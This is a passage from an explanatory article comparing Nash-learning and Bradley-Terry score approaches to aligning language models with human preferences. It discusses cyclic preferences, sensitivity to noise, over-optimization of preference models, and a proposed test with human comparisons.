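An answer's share of the mixture can also fall when people like it more. If C improves and beats A 90 percent of the time instead of 80, C's share falls from 17 to 14 percent, while B's rises from 50 to 57. B gains because C's improvement hurts A, the answer that beats B. This makes sense in a game against an opponent, but it is an odd way to respond to people's preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also questions whether preparing for the worst opponent is the right aim, and calls Nash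 learning "intrinsically more pessimistic" than training on a reward. Its alternative repeatedly replaces the current answer with one that people tend to prefer, while staying close to the starting model. If that model gives A, B and C equally often and the method uses their log-odds, the final shares are about 27, 39 and 34 percent.

### The case for keeping a score

A general preference model can represent any cycle, including one created by the way developers collected the data. If annotators have no preference among three answers, and a cycle arises only because they favor whichever answer they see first, the general preference model will learn that cycle, while a Bradley-Terry model will correctly give all three answers the same score.

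The mixture can also make tiny differences look important. If A beats B 50.1 percent of the time, B beats C 50.2 percent and C beats A 50.3 percent, the von Neumann winner is still a third A, half B and a sixth C, although sampling error could easily produce such margins. Bradley-Terry scores for the three answers would be almost equal. A KL penalty helps by keeping the shares close to those of the starting model.

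A language model trained without a score can still exploit mistakes in what it is trained on. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that Nash methods usually rely on a fixed preference model, and cites evidence that general preference models remain vulnerable to over-optimization. A single score is easier to check, because a developer can sort the answers by it and read the top ones.

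A score also loses little when preferences are close to transitive. Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning give the same answer without a KL penalty if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that with a penalty, the two answers stay close as long as the cyclic part of the preferences is small. For questions with a correct answer, such as whether a program runs, there is little reason to expect cyclic preferences.

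The best reason to give up the score would be evidence that a model that allows cycles predicts new human judgments better than Bradley-Terry does. The test would have people compare all three pairs among the same three answers several times. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a test, because the cycles in their data were artificial.
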